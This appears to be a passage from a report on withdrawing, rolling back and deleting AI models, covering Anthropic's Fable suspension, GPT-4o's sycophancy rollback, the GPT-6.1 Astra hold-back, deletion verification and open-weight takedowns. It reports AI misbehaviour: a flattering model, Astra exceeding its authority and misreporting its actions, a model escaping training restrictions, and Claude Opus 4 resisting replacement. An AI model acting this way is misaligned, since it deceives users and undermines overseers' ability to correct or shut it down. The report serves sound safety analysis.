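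Anthropic then tested other models and reported that several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. It said every model it tested, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If this is right, attackers who lost Fable on June 12 could have done the same work with another model that evening. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result and published only a short summary of the tests. It also said that the Commerce Department's AI testing center had examined Fable's old and new safeguards and found them extremely strong.

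Anthropic objected mainly to the standard the government had applied. It thinks nobody can currently make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so hardly any new model could stay on the market if one narrow jailbreak were enough reason to withdraw it. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic wrote of "recalling a commercial model," although this was only a withdrawal.

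The government has said less publicly about its reasons. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials at first described the evidence only verbally. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the administration feared hostile actors could jailbreak the models. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, mentions a broader concern that military or intelligence agencies in China, Russia and other countries could misuse advanced models. That would explain why the order was about foreigners, but it does not answer Anthropic's point that those agencies could get the same help from other models.

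A defender of the order could reply that officials could not have known on June 12 how narrow the jailbreak was. Fable shared its underlying model with Mythos, so a wider hole in its safeguards could have given the public an unusually powerful tool for attacking computers. Suspending Fable for a few weeks would do relatively little harm if the fear proved unfounded, because Anthropic could turn it back on. This is a reasonable argument for a brief suspension while experts investigate, but a weaker one for keeping the model off the market once the investigation had shown that the risk was small.

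On June 26 the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos for a group of American users, which Bove puts at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic made Fable available worldwide again on July 1, nineteen days after suspending it. Access through its cloud partners had to be restored separately. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, it said, blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead. The classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before.

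According to Sobhan, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for its models and report malicious activity. He added that his department could reimpose the restrictions if the company failed to do so or if circumstances changed. Withdrawing a model to protect one country can look like a threat to another country whose businesses depend on it. Some European lawmakers called the department's power a "kill switch" and said the European Union needed its own AI.

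The episode shows that a developer can cut off access to a hosted model worldwide within a day of an order. But Fable had been public for only three days, so few organizations could have come to rely on it. There is also no public evidence that the jailbreak had led to any attacks that the suspension would have had to stop.

### OpenAI's rollback of a GPT-4o update

A developer that has kept a good earlier version of a model can remove a faulty one without interrupting its service. OpenAI did this in April 2025 after an update to GPT-4o made the model too eager to please, a fault researchers call sycophancy. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

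OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and its own monitoring had convinced the company that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. This quickly reduced the problem without changing the weights. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

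OpenAI fully controlled the model but still needed about two days to remove the fault after recognizing it. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so many people could have received bad advice in those few days.

OpenAI could have avoided the problem if it had listened to some of its testers, who said before the launch that the model felt slightly off. But its automated tests looked good, a small group of users liked the update in a trial, and none of the tests it required before a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI suspects that one cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can reward a model for agreeing with people. If so, the trial was a poor safeguard, because people who enjoy flattery would also rate a flattering model well in a trial. OpenAI has since promised to treat such faults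 as reasons to block a launch, even when test and trial results are good.

### The return of GPT-4o in August 2025

Users persuaded OpenAI to reverse its next attempt to remove a version of GPT-4o. On August 7, 2025, the company made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and took GPT-4o away from most users without warning. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that by that Sunday, chief executive Sam Altman had promised to bring it back. He wrote that suddenly removing models people relied on for work had been "a mistake." He also admitted that OpenAI had botched the launch (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch*).

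Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analyzed 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #Keep4o to find out what had upset people. About 27 percent expressed an emotional attachment to GPT-4o, such as seeing it as a friend or companion. About 13 percent described practical dependence on it. One user who ran a creative business wrote that losing the model without notice was a huge blow. Many also resented having no choice, and posts about this were more likely to frame the protest in terms of users' rights. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people may exaggerate their grief in public, so the percentages do not describe ChatGPT users in general.

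Similar complaints appear elsewhere. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares Japanese and English comments, quotes a Japanese user who cried all morning and begged to be able to choose the earlier model. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) covers a much larger set, about 57,000 posts. It identifies how the transition was handled as a separate theme, with users discussing how much notice they got and whether the replacement was ready.

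These attachments can make even a harmful model harder to withdraw. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model trained to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. This can happen without the model having any goal of its own, because people become fond of a model that comforts and agrees with them, then defend it when the developer wants to replace it. The fault that OpenAI removed in April and the warmth that users missed in August were different, but both came from a model that was good at pleasing people.

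However, the August reversal is limited evidence of what would happen in an emergency. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o to simplify its product, not because it considered the model dangerous, so it lost little by restoring it. Users might also accept a sudden withdrawal more readily if the company could show them that the model was seriously hazardous. Platformer argued that people should normally get several months' notice, but made an exception for a risk of catastrophic harm.

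OpenAI handled the final removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT differently, announcing it two weeks in advance, on January 29. The company said it had already given newer models more warmth and more settings for conversational style (OpenAI, 2026). By then only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, though with hundreds of millions of users that could still mean several hundred thousand people. OpenAI removed the model on February 13.

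### Holding a model back before release

A developer avoids most of these difficulties if it finds the fault before anyone outside the company uses the model. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but confirmed on September 28 that it would not because the model had failed to meet its safety standards in internal tests, according to CNA's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026).

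The model sometimes went beyond its authorized task without asking the user, and it did not always accurately report what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model showed more of what OpenAI calls deceptive behavior than its predecessor. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the company wanted a model that would not give up when a task became difficult, but that a more persistent model might also be more likely to take unsafe or unauthorized steps.

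Unlike the suspension of Fable, OpenAI's decision left no customer without a working tool and didn't require any cloud company to change its service. OpenAI could make it based on its own tests, without waiting for complaints. But OpenAI still had the weights, and an unreleased model can do damage while its developer trains or tests it, as happened in the intrusion into Hugging Face that July.

On September 20 another unreleased OpenAI model got around restrictions meant to keep it off the internet during training, and contacted a public chatbot. A monitoring system alerted the company after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for roughly two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it, according to Mint. OpenAI then halted training, testing and tool use by its most capable models until it had better precautions, in effect withdrawing them from its own staff for those purposes.

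No emergency withdrawal on the scale of Fable's seems to have followed by early December 2026, but developers have been more cautious about releasing models. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public at its launch on September 30. Two months later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic also postponed the early training of its next model from November to January and said it would wait 14 days before using any newly trained model for AI research. Chief executive Dario Amodei described the training delay as a precaution, not a response to a particular danger.

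### What a successful withdrawal depends on

Withdrawal is easiest when few organizations hold or serve the model. Anthropic and three cloud companies offered Fable, and Anthropic knew whom to contact. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers keep control of access and take particular care when a partner has its own copy of the weights. They exclude open-weight models from their scheme because nobody could enforce most of its restrictions on them.

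Speed matters because an automated system can do a lot of damage before anyone understands what is happening. In 2012 faulty trading software cost the financial firm Knight Capital $440 million in less than an hour. A response as slow as the one on September 20 would have come too late. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suggest that some restrictions should start automatically, for example when users mark an unusually large share of answers as unsatisfactory. But a trigger that is too sensitive will keep interrupting the service needlessly, and staff may begin to ignore its alarms.

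Somebody also needs the authority to act on a warning. In another scenario from *Deployment corrections*, a model starts hijacking other users' requests at night, while the chief executive and the head of security are asleep. The leader of the security team shuts the model down without asking them, because the company's emergency plan allows it. Without such a plan, the team might have waited until morning. Senior managers also have reasons to hesitate, since a shutdown costs money and may send customers to a less careful competitor.

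The remaining condition is that users have a substitute they can tolerate. Opus 4.8 was available throughout the suspension of Fable, and the previous version of GPT-4o was ready when OpenAI needed it. A hospital or power company may need more, such as staff who can take over the work until a replacement is ready. O'Brien and colleagues expect the problem to grow as more people use AI models for more sensitive tasks. Hardly anyone had come to depend on Microsoft's chatbot Tay or Meta's science model Galactica by the time they were withdrawn. Microsoft withdrew Tay after 16 hours because of its offensive messages, and Meta withdrew Galactica after three days because it made things up.

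Users now object even to routine retirements. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 would leave ChatGPT on December 23, under a general policy of retiring models two generations old to free computing power for newer ones. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model's demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026) quotes one user who planned to cancel a subscription and another who said no newer model came close for cybersecurity research. These users had weeks to prepare, which they would not have in an emergency. For emergencies, O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to agree on restrictions with customers beforehand and to make exceptions in contracts that guarantee continuous service, so that a company does not feel obliged to put a dangerous model back online.

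## Can anyone prove that an AI model has been deleted?

Anthropic could suspend Claude Fable 5 within a day because it only had to change how its servers answered requests, leaving the weights in place. To delete the model, Anthropic would have had to find every copy of the weights, and a skeptical government might then have asked for proof that none was left. A well-organized developer can probably destroy all the copies it holds, but nobody can currently prove to an outsider that it has done so.

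### Where copies accumulate

Developers train a large model on thousands of chips, usually divided into groups that each hold a working copy of the weights. Each group processes different data, and the groups regularly exchange results to keep their copies identical. The training software also saves checkpoints so that training can resume after a hardware failure. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that ordinary training therefore creates many copies of a model on many chips. A checkpoint from the last days of training may be almost as capable as the finished model, so deleting only the finished version achieves little.

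More copies appear once the model is in use. Each group of machines that answers requests loads the weights into memory, usually from a nearby disk so that it can restart quickly. Turning off the power erases the copy in memory but not the one on the disk. A cloud company that serves the model from its own data centers also has copies. Storage systems often duplicate files in case a disk fails, and many keep a deleted file for some weeks in case the deletion was a mistake.

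Engineers also make altered versions of a model. They compress the weights by storing each number less precisely, for example with 4 bits instead of 16, which cuts the file to about a quarter of its size and often reduces the model's ability only slightly. They also fine-tune the model, which means training it further for a particular task or customer. An administrator can look for stray copies by comparing a short digital fingerprint of each file with the original's. But changing even one number changes the fingerprint, so this search would miss the compressed and fine-tuned versions, many of which could still do whatever made the original dangerous.

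An automated system can delete every copy listed in the company's register in one operation, whereas a developer that had to search for each of a thousand copies separately would probably miss some. The copies most likely to survive are those nobody registered, such as one an engineer put on a test machine and forgot.

### How to erase a copy

When someone deletes a file, the computer usually removes only the record of where the file is. The data stay on the disk until other data replace them, and recovery software can often read them. Overwriting the file replaces the data themselves. This works well on a traditional hard disk but less reliably on a solid-state drive. A solid-state drive moves data around to spread the wear, and it may leave an old copy where the computer cannot reach it.

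*Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines successful erasure as making access to the data "infeasible for a given level of effort." Erasure is therefore a matter of degree, like other ways of undoing a release. According to Cyber Compliance Watch's summary, the guidelines describe three methods. An organization can "clear" a drive by overwriting the storage that users can reach, which stops casual recovery. It can also "purge" the drive with stronger techniques meant to defeat a specialist laboratory, or destroy it, for instance by shredding.

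One way to purge a drive is cryptographic erasure. If a developer stores the weights only in encrypted form, nobody can use them without the key, a short string of secret data. Destroying the key makes every copy encrypted with it useless at once, including copies in forgotten backups, so the developer doesn't have to find and overwrite each one.

However, cryptographic erasure fails if anyone has kept another copy of the key or an unencrypted copy of the weights. Most systems also have to decrypt the weights to run the model, so anyone who can read the machine's memory at that point can save a copy that works without the key. A cloud provider or another outside party may also hold the keys. NIST says the final guidelines, published in September 2025, clarify when relying on externally managed keys may be acceptable.

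A developer could probably delete its model with high confidence if it had encrypted every stored copy from the first day of training and let few people handle decrypted weights. If it instead began looking for copies only after an emergency, it would have to rely on its engineers' memories.

### Barnett's argument that deletion is unverifiable

Suppose a developer has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe, and the developer's government wants to assure a rival government that the model is gone. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks providing that assurance could be infeasible even if the developer had deleted every copy.

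His first point is that weights are easy to copy. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A connection of 10 gigabits per second could send that much data to another building in about 13 minutes. Barnett adds that training has already spread copies over many chips and checkpoints. The rival's inspectors would therefore not know how many copies to look for, and however many they found, they could not rule out another.

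The developer might offer tamper-proof logs of everything that happened during training. Barnett replies that someone could still take the weights through a side channel, by measuring physical traces of a chip's work, such as its power use, and inferring the weights from them. This premise is less secure than the others, because Barnett says only that such extraction is potentially possible and describes no case of anyone extracting a model of this size.

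His case does not depend on it, though, because the developer itself may want to keep a copy. A model powerful enough to be worth deleting is also valuable. The developer can get weights out of its own secure hardware much more easily than a thief could, because it controls the building and employs the people who maintain the machines. Inspectors would need security that works against the owner, and most security systems are designed to protect the owner from outsiders.

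A hidden copy would also be usable. Barnett notes that a developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used for AI, to train a leading model, but only a few to run it. He concludes that "the verifiable deletion of AI model weights is an unsolved problem" and that governments would do better to prevent the training of such models. If someone trains one anyway, he wants the authorities to monitor what the developer runs on its chips and whether weights leave its systems. He admits this may not be enough, since a copy could have left before monitoring began.

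The argument is convincing for rival governments, which have reason to suspect each other and much to lose from a hidden copy. Barnett cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to invasive monitoring of nuclear sites, as a precedent for inspections. But inspectors learn more from counting missiles than from counting files, because missiles, unlike files, cannot be copied in 13 minutes. A government dealing with a company under its own laws can often accept weaker evidence, because it can question the staff and punish them for lying. Barnett says his proposals are less useful to governments willing to accept considerably lower assurance.

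### What logs, chips and cryptography can show

Access logs record who opened or copied a file and when. They are very useful to a developer that honestly wants to find stray copies of a model. An auditor can compare the logs with the list of deleted copies and ask engineers about any gaps. This may expose carelessness or a clumsy lie, but a log covers only the systems connected to it. If an employee copied the weights to a private drive before logging began, the records could be complete from then on and still not show that copy.

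Hardware attestation is meant to reduce the need to trust the developer. A chip uses a secret key from its manufacturer to sign a statement about the software it is running. If every chip that ever handled the weights had reported in this way, and the approved software never released the weights unencrypted, an inspector would have a chain of custody for every copy. The system would have to be in place before training and resist tampering by the developer, which owns the chips. Barnett describes work on monitoring chips as early and says it must get beyond prototypes and withstand attacks by states.

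Cryptographers have come closest to proving deletion with proofs of secure erasure, which let an inspector check that a device has erased its own memory. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) traces the software version of the idea to a 2010 protocol by Perito and Tsudik. The inspector sends the device a random sequence as large as the device's entire memory, and the device must send it back. Random data cannot be compressed, so the device has to overwrite everything it held to store the sequence.

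If the device keeps *s* bits of the old data, it lacks room for *s* bits of the random sequence and has to guess them, so its chance of answering correctly is at most 2⁻ˢ. If it keeps just 30 bits, about as much as four letters of text, it has roughly a one in a billion chance of passing. A device that kept a terabyte of weights would have no realistic chance of passing.

Sending that much random data to a device with a large memory is slow. A 2011 protocol by Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs therefore sends only a short random value, and the device has to use it to compute a much larger set of numbers that should fill its whole memory.

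Both methods fail if the device can get help from a second machine, for example by sending it the random sequence and retrieving it when the inspector wants an answer. Most software protocols have therefore assumed that the device is cut off from the network during the test. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) presents three protocols that are secure without complete isolation, as long as communication with the outside helper is relatively slow.

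Even a perfect protocol of this kind can prove erasure on only one device. The formal definition in *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) requires the random data to fill all of that device's writable memory. So an inspector has to know how much memory the device has, and learns nothing about a drive that someone unplugged beforehand. A developer could wipe every machine in a data center, pass every test, and still have a copy of the model elsewhere.

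Another approach is to verify which model a company uses rather than which ones it has stored. *ZK-APEX* (2025) does this for unlearning, which means altering a model to remove the influence of particular data. The model's owner publishes a cryptographic commitment that binds it to the new weights without revealing them. A regulator or customer can then demand proof that each later answer came from those weights. *ZK-APEX* does not cover physical deletion of the old weights and notes that secure deletion often requires trusted hardware.

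Such proofs could assure customers that a company's official service no longer uses a withdrawn model, but they could not stop someone from running it on a machine that issues no proofs. To catch that, a government would need to monitor even small groups of AI chips, which Barnett thinks may be too difficult.

### Government orders to destroy models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has required companies to destroy models in several cases about improperly obtained data. Its 2021 settlement with Everalbum, the company behind the photo storage app Ever, was apparently the first to require this, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2021). Everalbum had used its customers' photos to develop facial recognition technology.

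The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum 90 days to destroy any models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with facial or other biometric data from the app's users. This wording is broad enough to cover many compressed and fine-tuned versions. The company had to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. It could keep material if another law or pending litigation required it to, but had to tell the FTC what it had kept and why.

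The order also let the FTC demand records, interview anyone at the company who agreed to talk, and pose as a customer, but it did not require anyone from outside to search the company's servers. The World Privacy Forum's *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case* describes a public comment, after which people could read the company's own account. Everalbum, which had by then renamed itself Paravision, covered the deletion in one sentence of its report, saying that it had submitted the required statements on time. It added that the technology it now sold was not trained on data from the Ever app.

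The FTC obtained similar terms in 2022 from WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo. The Justice Department, which announced a $1.5 million penalty, said the companies had marketed a weight management program to children as young as eight and illegally collected their data. The order, quoted in the law firm Wiley's newsletter *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022), again required the companies to destroy the affected models within 90 days and swear that they had done so.

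The pharmacy chain Rite Aid also had to tell others to delete their copies. It had used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and the FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, which led employees to follow, search and publicly accuse innocent customers. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) gave Rite Aid 45 days to delete the photos and videos and any models derived from them. Within 60 days, the company had to identify the third parties that had received any of this material, tell them to delete it and demand written confirmation. It then had to forward their replies to the FTC.

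Rite Aid had to attempt what this report calls a recall. This was feasible because the company could be expected to know whom it had dealt with, as in the 2005 recall of H2N2 influenza samples. But the order exempted government bodies that had received the material, and Rite Aid only had to ask the other recipients for confirmation, which they could refuse or give falsely. The settlement also required independent assessments of Rite Aid's information security program, but these did not cover whether the models had been deleted.

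Sworn statements are useful evidence because an executive who lies risks prosecution and a former employee may reveal the lie. They are much less reliable when the signer is honestly mistaken, since he or she may not know about a forgotten backup. They also suit the FTC's purpose better than Barnett's. The FTC wanted to stop companies from profiting from improperly obtained data, and a hidden facial recognition model earns little until somebody sells or uses it. A model that can help its owner attack computer systems, however, could do damage from a single hidden machine.

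### Reasons to keep the weights

Successful deletion is irreversible, so a developer that deletes a model by mistake may be unable to recover it. OpenAI could roll back its flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 only because it still had the previous version. Deleting a model's weights can also destroy evidence. After an incident like the Hugging Face intrusion, investigators may want to rerun the same models to find out why they behaved as they did.

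In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of every model it deploys for significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic wants to be able to bring old models back for users who value them and for researchers who want to compare them with newer ones. It also gives the more speculative reason that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

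Anthropic's safety argument comes from tests in which models faced replacement. Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence, mostly by ethical means, but when it had no other option it turned to what Anthropic calls "concerning misaligned behaviors". Anthropic hopes that retiring models in ways they find less threatening will reduce such behavior. If that is right, routine deletion could make some models harder to shut down safely. But the test scenarios were fictional, and the post reports no test of whether promising to preserve a model changes its behavior.

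Storing a model's weights costs little compared with keeping the model in service. Anthropic says the cost of keeping models in service grows roughly in proportion to their number, so it retires old models but keeps their weights. It retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, but made an exception to its usual practice of shutting old models down entirely, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*. Anthropic's customer page *Model deprecations* says the company hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point.

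A preserved model can be misused or stolen for as long as its weights exist. If thieves had a 1 percent chance of stealing it each year, their chance of succeeding at least once in thirty years would be about 26 percent. A thief who stole Fable's weights could run the model without the separate classifiers that blocked dangerous requests to it.

A developer can lower this risk by destroying the working copies and keeping one or two encrypted copies offline, with the key divided among several people. That seems a reasonable compromise for most retired models, since thieves would usually prefer the company's newer, more capable models. The case for deletion is stronger when a model has a dangerous ability that newer models lack or that the developer never meant to offer the public. Anthropic's commitment includes no exception for such a model.

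The commitment also does not settle who would look after the weights if Anthropic closed. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, welcomes the promise but suggests that the company arrange for somebody else to take over any weights that are not yet safe to release. Without such an arrangement, a bankrupt developer's creditors could sell its weights, which might be among its most valuable assets.

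## What happens when openly released model weights are taken down?

Closing the download page for published model weights does not bring back the copies people have already downloaded. A developer that keeps a model private can at least search its own machines for copies, but published weights go to people it doesn't know. The *International AI Safety Report* concludes that nobody can roll back all existing copies of a model once the public has been able to download it. Takedowns in 2024 and 2025 support this conclusion, although they also suggest that a takedown can reduce how many people use a model.

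### Why the copies are out of reach

The developer does not know who has the model. A download site can count downloads and may have some account names, but people who downloaded the file can pass it on by hard drive or file-sharing network without telling anyone. The developer therefore has no list of recipients like the one that made the 2005 recall of H2N2 influenza samples possible.

Even if the developer found a copy, it could not disable that copy remotely. A weights file is only a collection of numbers, and the software that runs it usually comes from someone else. Neither depends on the developer's servers, so a downloaded model works without an internet connection.

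The developer of an open-weight model also cannot force anyone to install a safer version. Anthropic could route every request to Claude Fable 5 through its new classifier, but an open-weight developer can only publish a correction. People can keep using the old file, and those who want to misuse the model have the most reason to keep it. Bengio and colleagues add that companies building products on an open-weight model inherit its flaws. A flaw can therefore persist in those products long after the developer has fixed its own version.

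*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. OpenAI could replace its flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025 because it ran the model itself. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month when the paper was written.

A developer has limited legal recourse. Many open-weight models come with a software license that lets anyone copy and redistribute them. Some licenses are stricter, but a developer can enforce them only after discovering a violation. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that people used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, a use that Meta's license explicitly prohibited.

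### Two Microsoft models that stayed in circulation

On April 15, 2024, Microsoft researchers released a family of language models called WizardLM-2. They deleted the models a few hours later because they had accidentally skipped a required test for toxic output, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. Several people had already downloaded the models and soon re-uploaded them to Hugging Face and the software-sharing site GitHub.

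One of these people, who uses the name alpindale, uploaded the largest version. In July 2026, more than two years after the takedown, alpindale's *WizardLM-2-8x22B* was still online, with 9,808 downloads in the previous month. The number of users is probably smaller, since one person or an automated system can download a file many times. The page repeats Microsoft's original description of the model and has no warning about the missed test.

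The WizardLM-2 takedown achieved little beyond ending Microsoft's own distribution. But Microsoft had withdrawn the models because of a procedural mistake, and there is no public sign that it tried to get the copies removed. It would have had trouble removing them because alpindale's page lists the Apache 2.0 license, which permits redistribution. The case therefore shows what happens when nobody tries to remove the copies, and it is weaker evidence of what would happen with a model that its developer considers dangerous.

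Microsoft had a more serious reason to withdraw VibeVoice, which turns a script into a spoken conversation up to 90 minutes long and can imitate a real person's voice from a recording. According to Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), the company released the model on August 25, 2025, then discovered people using it in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent." On September 5 it announced that it had removed the code for generating speech, but it did not describe the misuse.

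Microsoft also removed the weights of the larger of two versions, which had been online for about ten days. But a user called aoi-ot had already uploaded a complete copy to Hugging Face on September 4, according to AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice*. AEmotion Studio has since made its own copy for use with its software and restored the missing code from a version that other programmers had saved.

The model may now be easier to use than when Microsoft withdrew it. *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)*, by Bezzam, adapts it for Transformers, a widely used software library. Others have compressed it to run on cheaper computers. The Hugging Face collection *VibeVoice Models*, by the account vibevoice, lists about 21,700 downloads of the larger model, apparently over one month.

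After the takedown, Microsoft's own VibeVoice page still linked to the weights of the smaller version, which AEmotion Studio says can clone voices in the same way as the larger one. One of the people who re-uploaded the larger version maintains in *VibeVoice 7B* that Microsoft's MIT license allows redistribution, and invites any rights holder who disagrees to file a copyright complaint with Hugging Face.

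Microsoft had said that VibeVoice added a spoken disclaimer and an inaudible watermark to its recordings, and that the company logged requests to detect abuse. AEmotion Studio claims that all these protections are built into the weights and survive in its copy. This cannot be true of the logging, because weights are a file of numbers and cannot send records of requests to Microsoft. The disclaimer and watermark may survive if the model itself produces them, but a user can remove any protection that depends on the surrounding code.

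### The models of real people that Civitai banned

In May 2025 Civitai, a website where people share models for generating images, banned models designed to depict real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the site cited pressure from payment processors and new legislation. People had used many of these models to make sexual images of women without their consent. Most were LoRAs (low-rank adaptations), small add-on files that adapt a larger image model to draw a particular person.

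Civitai gave uploaders a short grace period before it deleted the models, and volunteers used it to save as many as they could. They organized on the chat service Discord, where some shared a program that moved models from Civitai to Hugging Face in batches. In July, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that more than 5,000 of the models had reappeared on that site.

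The volunteers gave many of the copies names such as "Test model," so nobody could find them by searching Hugging Face for a celebrity. They also built a separate website where a user could enter a model's old name or address and get a link to the new copy. The models were hard to find for anyone who didn't know about the website, including Hugging Face's moderators.

404 Media found the copies with the help of Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, two University of Zurich researchers who had kept a list of the models Civitai deleted. The list contained at least 50,000 models, so about a tenth of them were on Hugging Face. The volunteers were still uploading more, and nobody can count the copies on private drives. Still, most of the banned models had probably become harder to get, which makes this takedown more effective than Microsoft's.

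Hugging Face could have reduced the number further. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that the company removed some of the models after the publication sent it their addresses. Others stayed online, and the accounts that had uploaded many of them remained open. The Zurich researchers' list included a digital fingerprint of each deleted file, so Hugging Face could have found every exact copy it hosted by comparing these fingerprints with its own files. The volunteers might have evaded this by altering the files slightly, but that would have taken more work.

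The Civitai case also shows that advance notice can undermine the removal of an open-weight model. Two weeks' notice gave ChatGPT users time to prepare for the loss of GPT-4o, a hosted model, but Civitai's notice let volunteers make copies of open-weight models that the site could not delete. A developer that considers an open-weight model dangerous would do better to remove it without notice and explain afterward.

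### What a takedown achieves

A takedown mainly stops people who make little effort to find a copy. Bengio and colleagues think removal from sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. Someone who hears about a voice-cloning program and cannot find it in a few minutes may give up. Those who do find a copy have to trust that the stranger who uploaded it has not altered the weights or added malicious code.

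Use also tends to concentrate on a few well-known copies. A Hugging Face page called *VibeVoice*, duplicated from aoi-ot's copy of the model, recorded three downloads in a month, compared with about 21,700 for aoi-ot's. Hugging Face could therefore make the model much less convenient to obtain by removing a handful of pages. Obscure copies would remain, and users would probably find one eventually, but the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* notes that halting downloads can still slow a model's spread.

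A takedown can also end hosted access to a model. Many people use open-weight models through companies that run them on their own servers and charge for access. If those companies drop a model, anyone who still wants to use it needs suitable hardware and the skill to run the model themselves. The Hugging Face pages for two of the VibeVoice copies list no company that offers the model this way, but neither do the pages for most models on the site.

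Law-abiding firms may also avoid a model that its developer has withdrawn. A bank's lawyers would probably object to a customer service system built on one, because the choice could be hard to defend if something went wrong. Nobody seems to have measured this effect, which also depends on the license. AEmotion Studio openly uses the withdrawn VibeVoice model because it believes the original license remains in force. A license that required users to stop at the developer's request would give companies a stronger reason to comply, but it would have little effect on criminals.

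An epidemic dies out once its spread slows enough, but a released model remains a hazard even if downloads fall to zero, because everyone who already has the file can still run it or publish it again.

### Hardware needs and obsolescence

A copy is useful only to someone with a computer that can run it. The largest WizardLM-2 model has 141 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At 16 bits each, they take up about 280 gigabytes, far more than the memory of any graphics card made for home use. Compressed to 4 bits each, they still take up about 70 gigabytes. Someone without the hardware can rent it by the hour, but the rental company could notice any misuse and close the account.

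Smaller models need no special equipment. The larger version of VibeVoice is a 17.6-gigabyte download, and AEmotion Studio says it needs about 8 gigabytes of memory when compressed, which many gaming computers have. *VibeVoice 7B GGUF for audio.cpp* describes a test in which a less compressed version used about 13 gigabytes on a single high-end gaming card and produced 52 seconds of speech in roughly nine seconds.

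Hardware requirements are thus a stronger barrier to running large models, which also tend to be more capable. They do least to stop the people who might do the most harm with such a model, because a government or a well-funded criminal group can buy the machines. The barrier also weakens as chips improve and programmers find better ways to compress models.

Demand for an old model falls as better ones appear. In 2024 WizardLM-2's creators ranked it slightly behind a November 2023 version of GPT-4. By December 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had published an open-weight model that beat OpenAI's GPT-5 on many reasoning tests, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026). Few people looking for a capable free assistant would now choose WizardLM-2. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that developers speed up this decline by replacing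 a harmful model with a safer version.

Releasing a better AI model may draw users away from an old one, much as a new virus displaced the 1977 influenza strain, but it does not delete the copies people already have. Users who simply want a good model should switch, but those who prefer the old one for its weaker safeguards have no reason to. The old model also keeps its abilities, so if it can help someone design a pathogen in 2026, it can still do so in 2036, and only better defenses will make that help less dangerous.

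### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

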